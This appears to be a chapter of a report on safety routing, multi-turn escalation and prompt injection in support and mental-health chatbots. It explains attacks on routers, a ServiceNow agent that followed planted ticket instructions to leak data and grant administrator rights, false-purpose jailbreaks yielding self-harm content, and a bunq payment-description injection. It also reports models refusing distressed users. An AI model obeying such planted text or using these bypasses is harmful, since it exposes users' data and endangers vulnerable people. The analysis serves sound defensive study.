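A correct alarm from a precheck classifier is useful only if the software acts on it, often by having a router send the message somewhere other than the usual model. The router can send a message to the wrong place even when the classifier has scored it well, and an attacker who influences the routing may never have to get past the best-protected model.

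### From a message to a destination

A router takes in the user's new message, usually with some of the conversation before it. It computes a score, compares the score with a threshold and selects a destination. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, a study of attacks on routers, describe how this works in RouteLLM, a set of open-source routers that choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. The score *P* is the estimated probability that the strong model would give the better answer, and the operator sets the threshold α:

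if *P* ≥ α, send the message to the strong model; otherwise, send it to the weak model

Raising α saves money because fewer messages reach the strong model. Some routers estimate *P* by finding similar past messages for which people compared the two models' answers, while others use a classifier trained on such comparisons. Either way, the score predicts answer quality and does not measure danger. If a patient writes that they have stopped taking their tablets, the message is short and simple, so a router built to save money could well send it to the weak model.

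ChatGPT had routing of this kind in mid-2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explains that the fast "Instant" model could hand a complex request to a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and that users could turn this switching off. When subscribers to two of the paid plans sent 160 messages within three hours, ChatGPT also switched them to a smaller model until the limit reset. Few people write that much, but someone talking through a very bad night might, and they would then get a weaker model for reasons unrelated to risk.

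Routing for safety uses a different score, which estimates how sensitive or dangerous a conversation is. The router sends a high-scoring conversation to a model that should handle it better, even if the question is easy. Transfers between specialised agents depend on the task, so a billing question goes to the billing agent. The receiving agent may have tools and access that the previous one lacked, which makes a wrong transfer a security problem as well as a nuisance.

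A human handoff sends the conversation to a person, and capacity is limited. Some services have people review conversations without taking them over, which can bring help but doesn't give the user a person to talk to in the chat. In 2025, OpenAI said that it sent the conversations of users who were planning to harm others to a small team, which could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. For teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes trained reviewers who help decide whether to notify the parent of possible serious self-harm.

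### Safety routing in ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a general assistant, but many people use it for support, and OpenAI has described its safety routing publicly. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, described a router that already chose between fast chat models and reasoning models based on the conversation's context. OpenAI said it would soon use the router to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

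By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that routing worked message by message and that each switch was temporary. The more careful model might therefore answer a user's most alarming message, while the ordinary model answered a quieter one sent straight afterwards. How often this happened would depend on how much weight the router gave to earlier messages, which OpenAI did not specify.

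On 3 October 2025, OpenAI began routing sensitive messages from users of the automatic setting or of other non-reasoning models to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the updated model handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did and answered sooner. Faster answers are valuable in a crisis, but the notes give no figures for the comparison.

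OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports an automated evaluation in which the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. This is evidence that the new destination for routed conversations was better than the old default model, but the evaluation doesn't compare it with the reasoning model it replaced. OpenAI also chose the conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9 per cent is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

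That arrangement changed in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT, along with GPT-4o, an older model some users had become attached to. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described training the default model itself to recognise danger from context, aided by short safety notes carried between conversations. It did not mention sending anyone to a different model.

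GPT-6 became the model for ordinary chats in October 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list GPT-6 Sol for most paid plans and GPT-6 Luna for free users and those on the cheapest paid plan, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a later move to GPT-6.2. The launch announcement does not mention safety routing, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still diverts distressed users to a different model. If it doesn't, the model that answers them depends mainly on their subscription and settings.

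Automatic switching to reasoning models for difficult questions has also become less common. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that OpenAI removed it for free users and subscribers to the cheapest plan in December 2025. *ChatGPT Models Explained* (Leviim, 2026), a software vendor's guide, says OpenAI removed it from two of the more expensive plans in September 2026. These changes affect how difficult questions are routed, not how distressed users are, but they mean that the model a user starts with answers more of their questions.

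### Complaints about needless switching

Many users objected to the safety router as soon as they noticed it. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers angry that ChatGPT moved them off their chosen model when a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT switched models without notifying users, often in response to harmless emotional or personal messages or to questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness.

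Most of the technical evidence came from one user, Lex, who argued from conversation data in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that the router acted on far more than acute distress. Such data can show that harmless messages triggered a switch, but not what share of all harmless messages did.

Turley replied that the switch resembled the existing routing of hard questions to reasoning models, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. He also described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category than the acute distress OpenAI had given as its example at the start of September. His reply therefore partly confirmed the complaint about the breadth of the routing. OpenAI made a stronger defence a month later, when it said of detecting rare, dangerous conversations in general that finding a useful share of them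 requires tolerating some false positives.

Telling users which model is active helps only if the label is correct. In August 2026, users in an OpenAI forum thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), reported that a small, older model seemed to be answering them even though they had selected a stronger one and the display still named it. A reply in the thread promised an investigation. The users may have been mistaken about the cause, but a fault like this could send a conversation to the wrong model without any attacker.

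### How routing errors add up

A safety router can err by leaving a risky conversation on the ordinary path or by diverting a harmless one. Besides its immediate drawbacks, a needless diversion may make later risk harder to detect. A user who learns that mentioning sadness changes the chatbot's manner may stop mentioning it, which leaves the router with less evidence if that user's condition gets worse.

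The harm from leaving a risky message on the ordinary path depends on how well the ordinary model copes with it. An operator can calculate the combined effect by multiplying, for each path, the share of risky messages sent there by the failure rate there, and adding the results. With *s* for the share and *f* for the failure rate:

overall failure rate = (*s*₁ × *f*₁) + (*s*₂ × *f*₂) + … for every path

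Suppose that 80 per cent of risky messages go to a model that fails on 20 per cent of them, and the other 20 per cent go to a stronger model that fails on 2 per cent. The overall failure rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2, which is 16.4 per cent. The table shows what different improvements would achieve. All the figures are invented.

| Change | Sent to stronger model | Weaker model fails | Stronger model fails | Overall failure |
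|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 2% | 16.4% |
| Stronger model becomes perfect | 20% | 20% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Weaker model fails half as often | 20% | 10% | 2% | 8.4% |
| Router finds far more risky messages | 80% | 20% | 2% | 5.6% |

Perfecting the stronger model achieves almost nothing because so few risky messages reach it. An operator that tests only its crisis model could report excellent results even though most people in danger are not routed to that model.

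When a router chooses between two models, its benefit equals the share of risky messages it sends to the stronger model multiplied by the gap between the models' failure rates. If that gap closes, a person whom the router misses is no worse off, which is the best argument for OpenAI's move towards training the default model to handle distress. The argument is weaker for people using an older or smaller model, where the gap may remain.

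The failure rate for each path must be measured on the messages that path actually receives. A router tends to catch open statements of danger and miss hints, and the weaker model may also handle hints badly. If the weaker model in the example fails on 30 per cent of the messages it receives rather than 20 per cent, the overall failure rate rises from 16.4 to 24.4 per cent. A test that gives every model the same mixture of messages would miss this increase.

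### How manipulated routers cause harm

Even without manipulation, early routers could increase the danger by sending harmful requests to the weaker model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested routers on 50 harmful requests. Three open-source routers sent 4, 8 and 48 per cent of them to the stronger model, GPT-4o, so none did better than choosing at random. Two commercial routers from Amazon, which chose between other pairs of models, sent 69 and 10 per cent to their stronger models.

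The weak model in the open-source tests, Mistral-7B, complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones. The router that sent only 4 per cent to GPT-4o would have let 96 per cent of those requests succeed, according to the formula above. Both models are now obsolete, so the percentages are poor evidence about current products.

Kassem and colleagues found that the open-source routers they tested chose models largely by topic. The routers sent nearly all coding and arithmetic questions to GPT-4o, including trivial ones that the weaker model could answer equally well. Small changes of wording could redirect 98 per cent of the messages tested from other topics. Nearly all the harmful requests that one router sent to the weaker model closely resembled examples in its training data. Training a router to predict which answer people prefer does not necessarily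 teach it to treat a dangerous request as a difficult one.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of harm from deliberately manipulating a router. In cost escalation, simple messages go to the expensive model, which wastes money. In quality hijacking, difficult messages go to the weak model and get poor answers. In safety bypass, a harmful request goes to a model that is less likely to refuse it. A malicious user can attempt a safety bypass from their own chat, but the other two attacks usually require altering other people's messages on their way to the chatbot, which is harder.

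The researchers tested four RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one, and set the thresholds so that half of ordinary messages went to each model. They varied the attacker's knowledge from full access to a router's internals to no access. They used 272 exam, arithmetic and open-ended questions to test cost escalation and quality hijacking, and 250 harmful prompts to test safety bypass. The harmful prompts came from 50 requests, each written in a plain version and four jailbreak versions.

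Driving up costs was the easiest harm to inflict. An attacker who could see a router's scores diverted to the strong model between 86 and 99 per cent of the arithmetic questions that would have gone to the weak one. The success of attempts to bypass safety depended heavily on the router. On the most vulnerable router, the same kind of attack raised the share of prompts that produced harmful replies from 42.8 to 73.4 per cent. On another, that share fell from 40.4 to 39.5 per cent because the attack tended to push prompts towards the strong model.

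These results also match the path calculation. On its own, the weak model gave harmful replies to 76 per cent of the prompts and the strong model to 10.4 per cent. An even split should produce 43.2 per cent, and the four routers produced between 40.4 and 45.2. The attack on the most vulnerable router sent 96.2 per cent of prompts to the weak model without making either model less safe. The formula then gives 73.5 per cent, almost exactly what the researchers measured.

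### A guard for the router

The researchers' defence, also called RerouteGuard, is a small classifier that screens messages before they reach the router. It judges whether each new message is of the same kind as each of four harmless examples, then takes a majority vote. This adds about a hundredth of a second.

Zhang and colleagues report that the detector caught essentially all the manipulated messages. They give its average false positive rate as below 2.5 per cent in one part of the paper and below 4 per cent in another. It also wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of a separate set of about 11,400 harmless but complex questions. General-purpose filters did much worse. An early version of Prompt Guard caught most of the manipulated messages but also flagged nearly all the normal ones, and Llama Guard performed at about the level of chance. Taking a majority vote among the four routers did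 not help, because text that misled one usually misled the others.

The guard was weaker against adaptive attacks. No revised attempts succeeded when attackers could see only scores, but 26 to 32 per cent succeeded when attackers had full access to the internals of both the router and the guard. Few outsiders would have such access to a commercial product, though an operator that uses published components gives attackers more to study.

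A more serious limitation for a support chatbot is that the researchers did not report how well the guard detects manipulation attached to a harmful request, the case that matters most for safety. They were concerned with cost escalation, so they trained the guard on simple, harmless questions, and all four of its test collections consist of ordinary questions with manipulating text added. The manipulations in the tests also came from the same three methods as those in training. Attack detectors can do badly on unfamiliar data, so the near-perfect score probably overstates how well the guard would detect a new method.

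RerouteGuard discards the messages it flags. That is reasonable for a service answering arithmetic questions, but a crisis chatbot that discarded even 2.5 per cent of harmless messages would leave some distressed people without a reply. Such a service could instead send flagged messages to its most careful model. An attacker trying to reach the weak model would gain nothing, and a user flagged by mistake would still get an answer. This would not prevent cost escalation, where the attacker is trying to reach the expensive model.

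### When agents pass tasks to more powerful agents

Transfers between agents add the problem of who has permission to do what. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, reported this problem in Now Assist, a set of AI agents made by the business software company ServiceNow. Costello found that an agent with a harmless job could use a more powerful one to carry out an attacker's instructions.

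Three default settings made this possible. The available language models supported "agent discovery", which lets one agent find others to help with a task. Agents deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and each new agent was visible to its teammates. A background component called the Orchestrator then looked for the agent best suited to each task. Because suitability is based on what an agent can do, a highly capable agent may be the best match for a request that nobody should carry out.

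In Costello's test, a user with few rights planted instructions in a support ticket. An administrator later asked an agent to categorise the ticket, a task the agent could do safely by itself. The agent followed the planted instructions and enlisted a second agent that could read and edit records. Confidential text from a ticket the user had no right to open then appeared in one they could read. In other tests, agents gave a user administrator rights or sent data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was active during the attack.

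The agents could do this because they ran with the privileges of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the planted text. Each component followed its settings. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as saying the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". ServiceNow confirmed to him that it had intended the behaviour and clarified its documentation.

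Costello staged the attack himself, so the account shows that it was possible, not how often anyone did it. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but most of the remedies the account recommends need no special product. Operators can require a person to approve each use of a powerful tool, and can put agents in separate teams so that one that reads untrusted text cannot call on one that changes records. In an account-support chatbot, the agent that reads customers' messages could then reach the agent that resets passwords only through a check of the customer's identity. Separate teams limit the damage but do not prevent the injection, since an attacker could still misuse whatever the first agent's own team can do.

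### Deliberate false alarms

A human handoff protects users only while someone is free to answer. A person who wants to disrupt a crisis service could try to keep its responders busy with invented emergencies. The risk classifier would be working correctly when it flagged them, because it can't tell a convincing lie from the truth. Cost escalation is roughly similar because the attacker directs traffic to the scarcest destination, and Zhang and colleagues found it easier to achieve than the other two harms. But their experiments measured the use of an expensive model, so they don't show how often people tie up human responders or how well crisis services cope.

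Even a modest number of false alarms could cause long waits. Suppose a team can take 20 handoffs an hour and 15 genuine ones arrive, so it keeps up comfortably. If 10 false ones also arrive each hour, the total rises to 25 and the queue grows by five every hour. After four hours, 20 people are waiting, and a new arrival waits about an hour.

Staff can reduce the harm by answering the most urgent cases first, although a determined hoaxer will describe an urgent case. The chatbot can keep talking to people while they wait, so they are not left without help. Raising the threshold for a handoff would shorten the queue, but the attacker would then have indirectly changed the routing for everyone else, and more people in real danger would stay with the ordinary model.

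## False purposes and gradual escalation in conversation

A router can act on danger only if something in the conversation triggers it, and some dangerous conversations contain no single alarming message. A request for help finding a new home for a cat is ordinary on its own, but it may be a sign that someone is putting their affairs in order if they wrote an hour earlier that they saw no reason to go on.

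### Why a screen that reads single messages fails

A precheck classifier that reads one message at a time estimates the probability of danger given only the latest message, *x*ₜ:

P(danger | *x*ₜ)

The safety layer needs the probability given everything the user has written so far:

P(danger | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ)

The two are equal only if the latest message contains all the relevant information from the earlier ones. *DeepContext* (2026), which proposes a detector with a running memory of the conversation, points out that current defences make this assumption even when they also read the chatbot's previous reply. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the question about the cat is the same text whether the writer is in danger or moving abroad, and a screen that reads only that text has to give it the same score in both cases.

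*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses the term "intent drift" for a conversation whose real goal gradually moves away from its declared or original one. It also describes a version relevant to account support, in which a chatbot may refuse to disclose a protected detail but give out several related ones over many turns. The user can then infer the protected detail, even though each disclosure passes its own check.

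The main model receives the earlier messages, but a respectable reason for a request can lead it to give them too little weight. Someone who says they want to hurt themselves and then gives a professional reason for asking about it has not taken back the first statement, and both could be true. A model that treats the professional reason as a replacement for the first statement disregards the most important fact in the conversation, that the user said they want to hurt themselves.

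### Six chatbots in 2025

Schoene and Canca (2025), in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, tested this weakness with two scripted conversations, one about self-harm and one about suicide. In each, the user first disclosed an intention to harm themselves, then gave a harmless-sounding purpose for the same enquiry without withdrawing the original statement. The chatbots generally responded to the disclosure by pointing the user towards help, but some changed their approach within a few turns. Safeguards failed in four of the six chatbots for self-harm and in two of the six for suicide.

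The count depends on a loose definition of failure. Schoene and Canca acknowledge that they set no strict threshold, and they counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet as failing the self-harm test although they describe its replies as only general information. The failures on suicide were more serious, and a doctor the researchers consulted confirmed that some of the information was dangerous. The paid version of ChatGPT failed both tests while the free version passed both, though both were running GPT-4o at least part of the time. With only one reported outcome per product and test, readers cannot tell whether different safeguards or chance explains the difference.

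Schoene and Canca suggest that the models either failed to retain the disclosure or gave more weight to the new purpose. They think the first explanation is unlikely because the chatbots otherwise kept track of the conversation. They could not inspect the models, so this remains a guess.

### Near-perfect scores on the same test

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash. The team ran each conversation 100 times per model and reported that nearly 100 per cent of replies were safe for Ash and for recent models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The lowest score they list is 98.9 per cent, for GPT-5.2 on suicide.

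These scores could mean that the models are robust in general or only that they pass this particular test, and several details suggest the latter. GPT-4o also scored above 99 per cent, although it had failed both tests in the paid version of ChatGPT, so newer models cannot fully explain the scores. Stamatis and colleagues used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, not ChatGPT. They also counted a reply as unsafe only if a judge model found that it contained enough information to answer the user's original question, which may be a stricter standard for failure than the earlier one.

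Developers also had time to prepare, because Schoene and Canca had told OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic about their results before publication. In the original study they adjusted the wording slightly for some chatbots, but the replication used fixed scripts. A chatbot's resistance to a fixed script is weak evidence that it would resist someone who rephrases after each refusal.

The percentages also appear to count replies rather than conversations. GPT-5.2's score of 98.9 per cent on suicide comes from 1,088 safe replies out of 1,100, with 11 replies in each of 100 conversations. The 12 unsafe replies could have fallen in as few as 2 conversations or as many as 12, so between 2 and 12 per cent of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply, compared with 1.1 per cent of replies.

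### What a stated purpose changes

A second test in the same paper is more informative about false purposes. Stamatis and colleagues took 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ten each on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and substance use. They ran each prompt 100 times, then added a short statement that the request had a harmless purpose. A judge model labelled a reply harmful if it could enable the behaviour or presented it as positive or normal.

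| Harmful replies | Self-harm and suicide, no purpose given | Self-harm and suicide, purpose given | Eating disorders, no purpose given | Eating disorders, purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% | 40.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 13.0% | 18.0% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% | 35.1% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% | 38.1% | 90.7% |
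| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 23.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 54.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |

On self-harm and suicide, the stated purpose more than quadrupled Kimi K2's rate of harmful replies, from 12.7 to 58.1 per cent. Ash's rate rose about 25-fold, from 0.4 to 10.0 per cent, but was still the lowest in the table. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 29 to 23 per cent, so the purpose didn't weaken its safeguards, but the model was still more than twice as likely as Ash to give a harmful reply. An operator choosing a model needs to know both the rate and how much a false purpose changes it.

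Kimi K2 was one of the models that scored nearly 100 per cent on the replicated conversations. Its rates in the two tests are not directly comparable because the second judge used a broader definition of harm. But the rise within the second test is large enough to show that resisting one well-known script does not make a model resistant to false purposes in general.

The test did not include a neutral follow-up for comparison, so asking twice may account for part of the rise. Repeating ten prompts 100 times measures how consistently a model responds to those prompts, but gives little evidence about how it responds to others. Stamatis and colleagues also ran every model without a system prompt or safety layer, so finished products might do better. The comparison favours their own product, Ash, though they published the large rise in its rate along with the rises for the other models.

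### When nobody is attacking

People in distress often write indirectly because they are ashamed, afraid of what will happen if they are open, or unsure how to say what they mean. A filter can misclassify this as an attacker's disguised wording, but the person usually wants to be understood.

In an audit of 20,000 real conversations, Stamatis and colleagues found an Ash user who had devised a private code for thoughts of self-harm and how strong they were, and had discussed it with the chatbot. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's separate risk classifier did not react, because the messages mentioned neither suicide nor self-harm. The conversational model recognised the code and gave the user crisis resources. A single case can't show how often the model catches what the classifier misses, but it does show that an explanation given earlier in a conversation can help the model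 recognise risk.

Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026), in *TherapyProbe*, looked for failures that develop in conversations like these. They tested three small open-source mental health chatbots with six simulated patients each, making 18 configurations. The simulated patients' distress, trust and openness changed depending on how the chatbot responded. A search program tried different directions for the conversation and concentrated on those that had led to failures.

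All three chatbots had given suitable resources for 85 to 92 per cent of 50 direct statements of crisis, but the search found 67 distinct failure paths, including 15 in which the chatbot missed a growing crisis. Every chatbot missed suicidal thoughts that the patient disclosed indirectly over several turns. The most common failure, with 19 paths, was a "validation spiral", in which the chatbot kept affirming the patient's hopelessness without offering another view or a way to cope. Each reply sounded kind, but the patient became more hopeless over the conversation.

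The program was searching for failures, so the 67 paths it found are not a failure rate. A random search with the same computing budget found 29. A small model identified the failures, and it made errors. A check against human labels found that about 18 per cent of the crisis failures it reported were wrong and that it missed about a quarter of the real ones. However, three practitioners who reviewed 12 of the transcripts agreed that the validation spirals were concerning. The finding that chatbots miss indirect disclosure is therefore more reliable than the exact count.

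In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured when chatbots' boundaries fail by running conversations of up to 20 turns between 50 simulated patients and DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. In one version, the patient followed a planned escalation whatever the chatbot said. In the other, a planning model chose each message in response to the chatbot's last reply. A conversation ended when the chatbot first breached a boundary, for example by guaranteeing that the patient would be fine, taking on a professional's role, or endorsing a harmful belief.

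| | Planned escalation | Adaptive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a breach | 87.3% | 88% |
| Average turn of first breach | 9.21 | 4.64 |
| Breaches that were false certainty or guarantees | 56.5% | 48.5% |

Adaptive pressure barely changed how many conversations failed, but it halved the time to failure. Cheng and colleagues compare this pressure to the way a very anxious person keeps asking for certainty, so the same pattern can come from a manipulator or a frightened person. Replies that approved of self-harm were rare. Most breaches were false reassurance, which would pass a filter for dangerous content but could persuade someone not to seek care.

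The word "drift" may exaggerate the effect of a conversation's length, which probably matters less than what happens in it. The planned conversations made harder demands in later turns, so a late breach could be a response to those demands rather than a sign of safeguards wearing down. GPT-5.2 also created the patients, played them and judged the replies, although the researchers checked logs from 20 of them. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), extending simulated conversations raised the average score for concerning behaviour by only 5.4 per cent.

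The rate of harmful behaviour also varies widely between products. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated crisis conversations of 20 turns each on publicly available chatbots. A judge model counted an average of 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation on companion apps, which offer users a simulated friend or partner. The average was 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5, but nearly half of the conversations with each of these two models still contained at least one harmful behaviour.

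### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

The most direct remedy is to give the classifier the earlier messages. MindGuard does this, and its developers tested it on simulated escalations. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), most of them also at Sword Health, built a larger system around the same kind of classifier, described in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. When the classifier flags a message, a slower model checks whether it is only a metaphor or an account of a past event. If that model confirms a risk, the software gives the main model clinical guidance on how to respond.

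The researchers based 200 simulated patients on real online posts, and psychologists labelled the resulting conversations. The system detected 92 per cent of the risky conversations but only 57 per cent of the individual risky turns. Part of this gap arises because the psychologists themselves often disagreed about the turn at which a risk began. But in about a fifth of the risky conversations, the system raised its first alarm at least two turns after the psychologists first marked a risk, which can be a serious delay in a crisis.

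Once the guidance reached the model, it raised the estimated probability of a properly escalated response, as judged by psychologists, from 62.9 to 88.5 per cent for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3 to 87.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. The system did not noticeably increase overreaction in conversations that contained a real risk.

The system's main drawback is that it wrongly flagged 15 per cent of safe conversations. If 10 in every 1,000 conversations were risky, it would catch about 9 of them and raise about 149 false alarms, so only 6 per cent of its alarms would be correct. It might raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use, because the safe conversations in the study also came from posts about mental health. Areias and colleagues had psychologists rate responses only in risky conversations, so they did not measure how an unnecessary safety response affects someone who is merely sad.

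Attack detectors can also analyze whole conversations. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the security company Zscaler. It converts each turn into a numerical summary, then compares the summaries and returns to the exact wording where needed. This requires much less computation than comparing every word with every other word.

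On 14,038 test conversations, the detector caught 92.1 per cent of attacks and flagged 2.8 per cent of safe conversations. A version that averaged the turns caught 75.6 per cent and flagged 4.6 per cent. Both versions started from the same language model for processing single turns, so most of the improvement probably came from modelling how the turns relate to each other.

Attacks made up 42 per cent of the test conversations, and at that rate 95.9 per cent of the alarms were correct. If only 1 per cent of conversations were attacks, about 25 per cent of alarms would be correct. The detector keeps only the latest 24 turns, so it can eventually lose an early disclosure. Hu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

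### Safety summaries across conversations

A classifier that reads the whole conversation still cannot see it once the user opens a new one. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to carry relevant context between conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT uses them later only if they are relevant to a serious concern. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation.

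In OpenAI's own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. Related training improved safe responses within single long conversations by 50 and 16 per cent respectively. OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If the 50 per cent is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, which would leave 70 per cent of responses unsafe, or from 60 to 90 per cent, which would leave 10 per cent unsafe.

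The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary can affect later conversations as well as the current one. For example, a user writing about a friend's crisis could get guarded answers about their own life if the summary named the wrong person. OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between ordinary replies written with and without summaries. This is reassuring, but OpenAI did not publish a false positive rate.

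The notes also reduce users' privacy, even when they are accurate. They concern some of the most sensitive things a person can disclose, and users may have opened a new conversation to leave those disclosures behind. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how long the company keeps the notes or whether users can read and correct them. Someone who fears a lasting record may also stop disclosing risk, as can happen with needless routing.

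### Keeping a warning active

A system with access to the whole conversation can still detect a disclosure and then act as though a later message had cancelled it. Schoene and Canca argue that a disclosure of imminent, serious harm should trigger protections that are much harder to undo. In practice, the software would store a risk state that a newly stated purpose alone could not clear.

Ash has a limited version of this. When its classifier confirms a suicide risk, Ash displays crisis resources and monitors the model's replies more closely for up to five turns or until the session ends. Stamatis and colleagues did not measure how much this monitoring adds by itself. Chandra and colleagues recommend going further, with a cumulative score across sessions and lower thresholds for people whose history suggests a higher risk, but they did not test either measure.

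If a warning stays active, a single false alarm can change every reply that follows. Stamatis and colleagues told their judge model that wrongly flagging someone is deeply harmful because it is distressing and damages trust. A long-lasting warning could also remain active after someone has recovered, while a short one could end in the middle of a crisis. An operator could let the warning fade gradually or have a person review it, but staff time for review is limited.

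A persistent state also doesn't help against someone who gives a false purpose from the start and never discloses any intent. Schoene and Canca concede this and suggest giving users access to different functions according to their verified credentials. This would help some professionals but would also require users to identify themselves.

The effect of a risk state depends on what the model does while that state is active. In *Risk and Refusal* (2026), Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues tested how eight models responded to disclosures of suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Without extra guidance, the models gave risky replies mainly because they overlooked the disclosure, but also because they refused to engage. Analysis of six open models suggested that they may refuse these disclosures through the same internal mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests. A risk state that only makes a model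 more cautious could therefore cause the model to turn away the person the state is meant to protect. When Goel and colleagues gave the models a response protocol developed by clinicians, the models' replies became less risky and they refused less often.

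## Hidden instructions in material the chatbot reads

A safety layer that tracks every word of a conversation can still miss an attack that the user did not type. Chatbots answer many questions from material that other people wrote, and if some of those people are hostile, the answer to an honest question can harm the user.

### How outside text reaches the model

A model has no information about a customer's last payment or a clinic's current guidelines until software fetches it and adds it to the text the model receives. For account records, the software fetches whatever belongs to that customer. For help articles and guidelines, it typically converts the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then selects the documents whose numbers are closest. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

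Planted text has no effect until the software retrieves it, which is why *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes retrieval as the bottleneck for these attacks. A doctored help article has to match the user's question to be retrieved, but a doctored account record reaches the model just by being in the customer's account.

| Material | Who can put text in it | When it reaches the model |
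|---|---|---|
| Help article or clinical guideline | Its publisher, the operator's staff, or an intruder in their systems | When a question matches its subject |
| Support ticket, email or uploaded document | Anyone who can contact the operator | When someone asks about the case |
| Payment description | Anyone who can send the customer money | When the customer asks about their payments |
| Imported clinical note or scan | An outside clinic or imaging provider | When someone asks about the patient |
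| The user's own message | Malicious software on the user's device | As soon as the user sends it |

Malicious software, such as a browser extension, can add text to a message after the user has written it. The model then receives the added text as part of the user's message. Goh and colleagues warn that imported notes and outside documents could carry instructions into systems connected to health records, where staff have little reason to suspect them.

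### Why checking the user's message is not enough

A precheck classifier that reads only the user's message will miss these attacks because the message itself, such as a request to see recent payments, is harmless. Operators can also run an attack detector on the retrieved material, but detectors often miss planted instructions.

Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, used medical questions to test a guard of this kind, a small model that rewrote the user's message to remove hostile instructions before the main model received it. They ran the tests on 13 older open models, some adapted for medicine. The hostile instruction was in the user's message in one set of tests and in a document supplied with the question in the other. A judge model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4.

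The guard reduced severe harm, rated 3 or 4, for all 13 models when the instruction was in the user's message. Llama-3.1-70B's severe-harm rate fell from 86.6 to 68.7 per cent. When the instruction was in a document, the share of answers rated 2 or higher rose slightly for every model, while severe harm fell for six models, rose for four and stayed the same for three.

The researchers tested each model on only 64 cases with a doctored document, so a single answer changed a rate by 1.6 percentage points. They also counted an answer as harmful whenever the judge's output was unusable, which happened more than a quarter of the time, so the absolute rates are probably too high. They supplied the doctored document every time, although retrieval might not have selected it. The contrast between the two kinds of attack is more reliable than the rates, because the guard never processed the documents.

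### The bunq payment

The Dutch online bank bunq (2025) says its assistant, Finn, had answered millions of customer questions by the end of 2025. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how a payment could make Finn act against a customer's interests. They work for Blue41, the security firm that found the weakness and helped bunq fix it.

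In the firm's demonstration, an outsider sent the customer two cents and put an instruction in the payment description. The customer later asked the assistant an ordinary question about recent transactions. To answer it, the software retrieved the payment records, including the outsider's description, and passed them to the model. The model followed the outsider's instruction and produced a fake request for the customer to confirm their identity with the bank.

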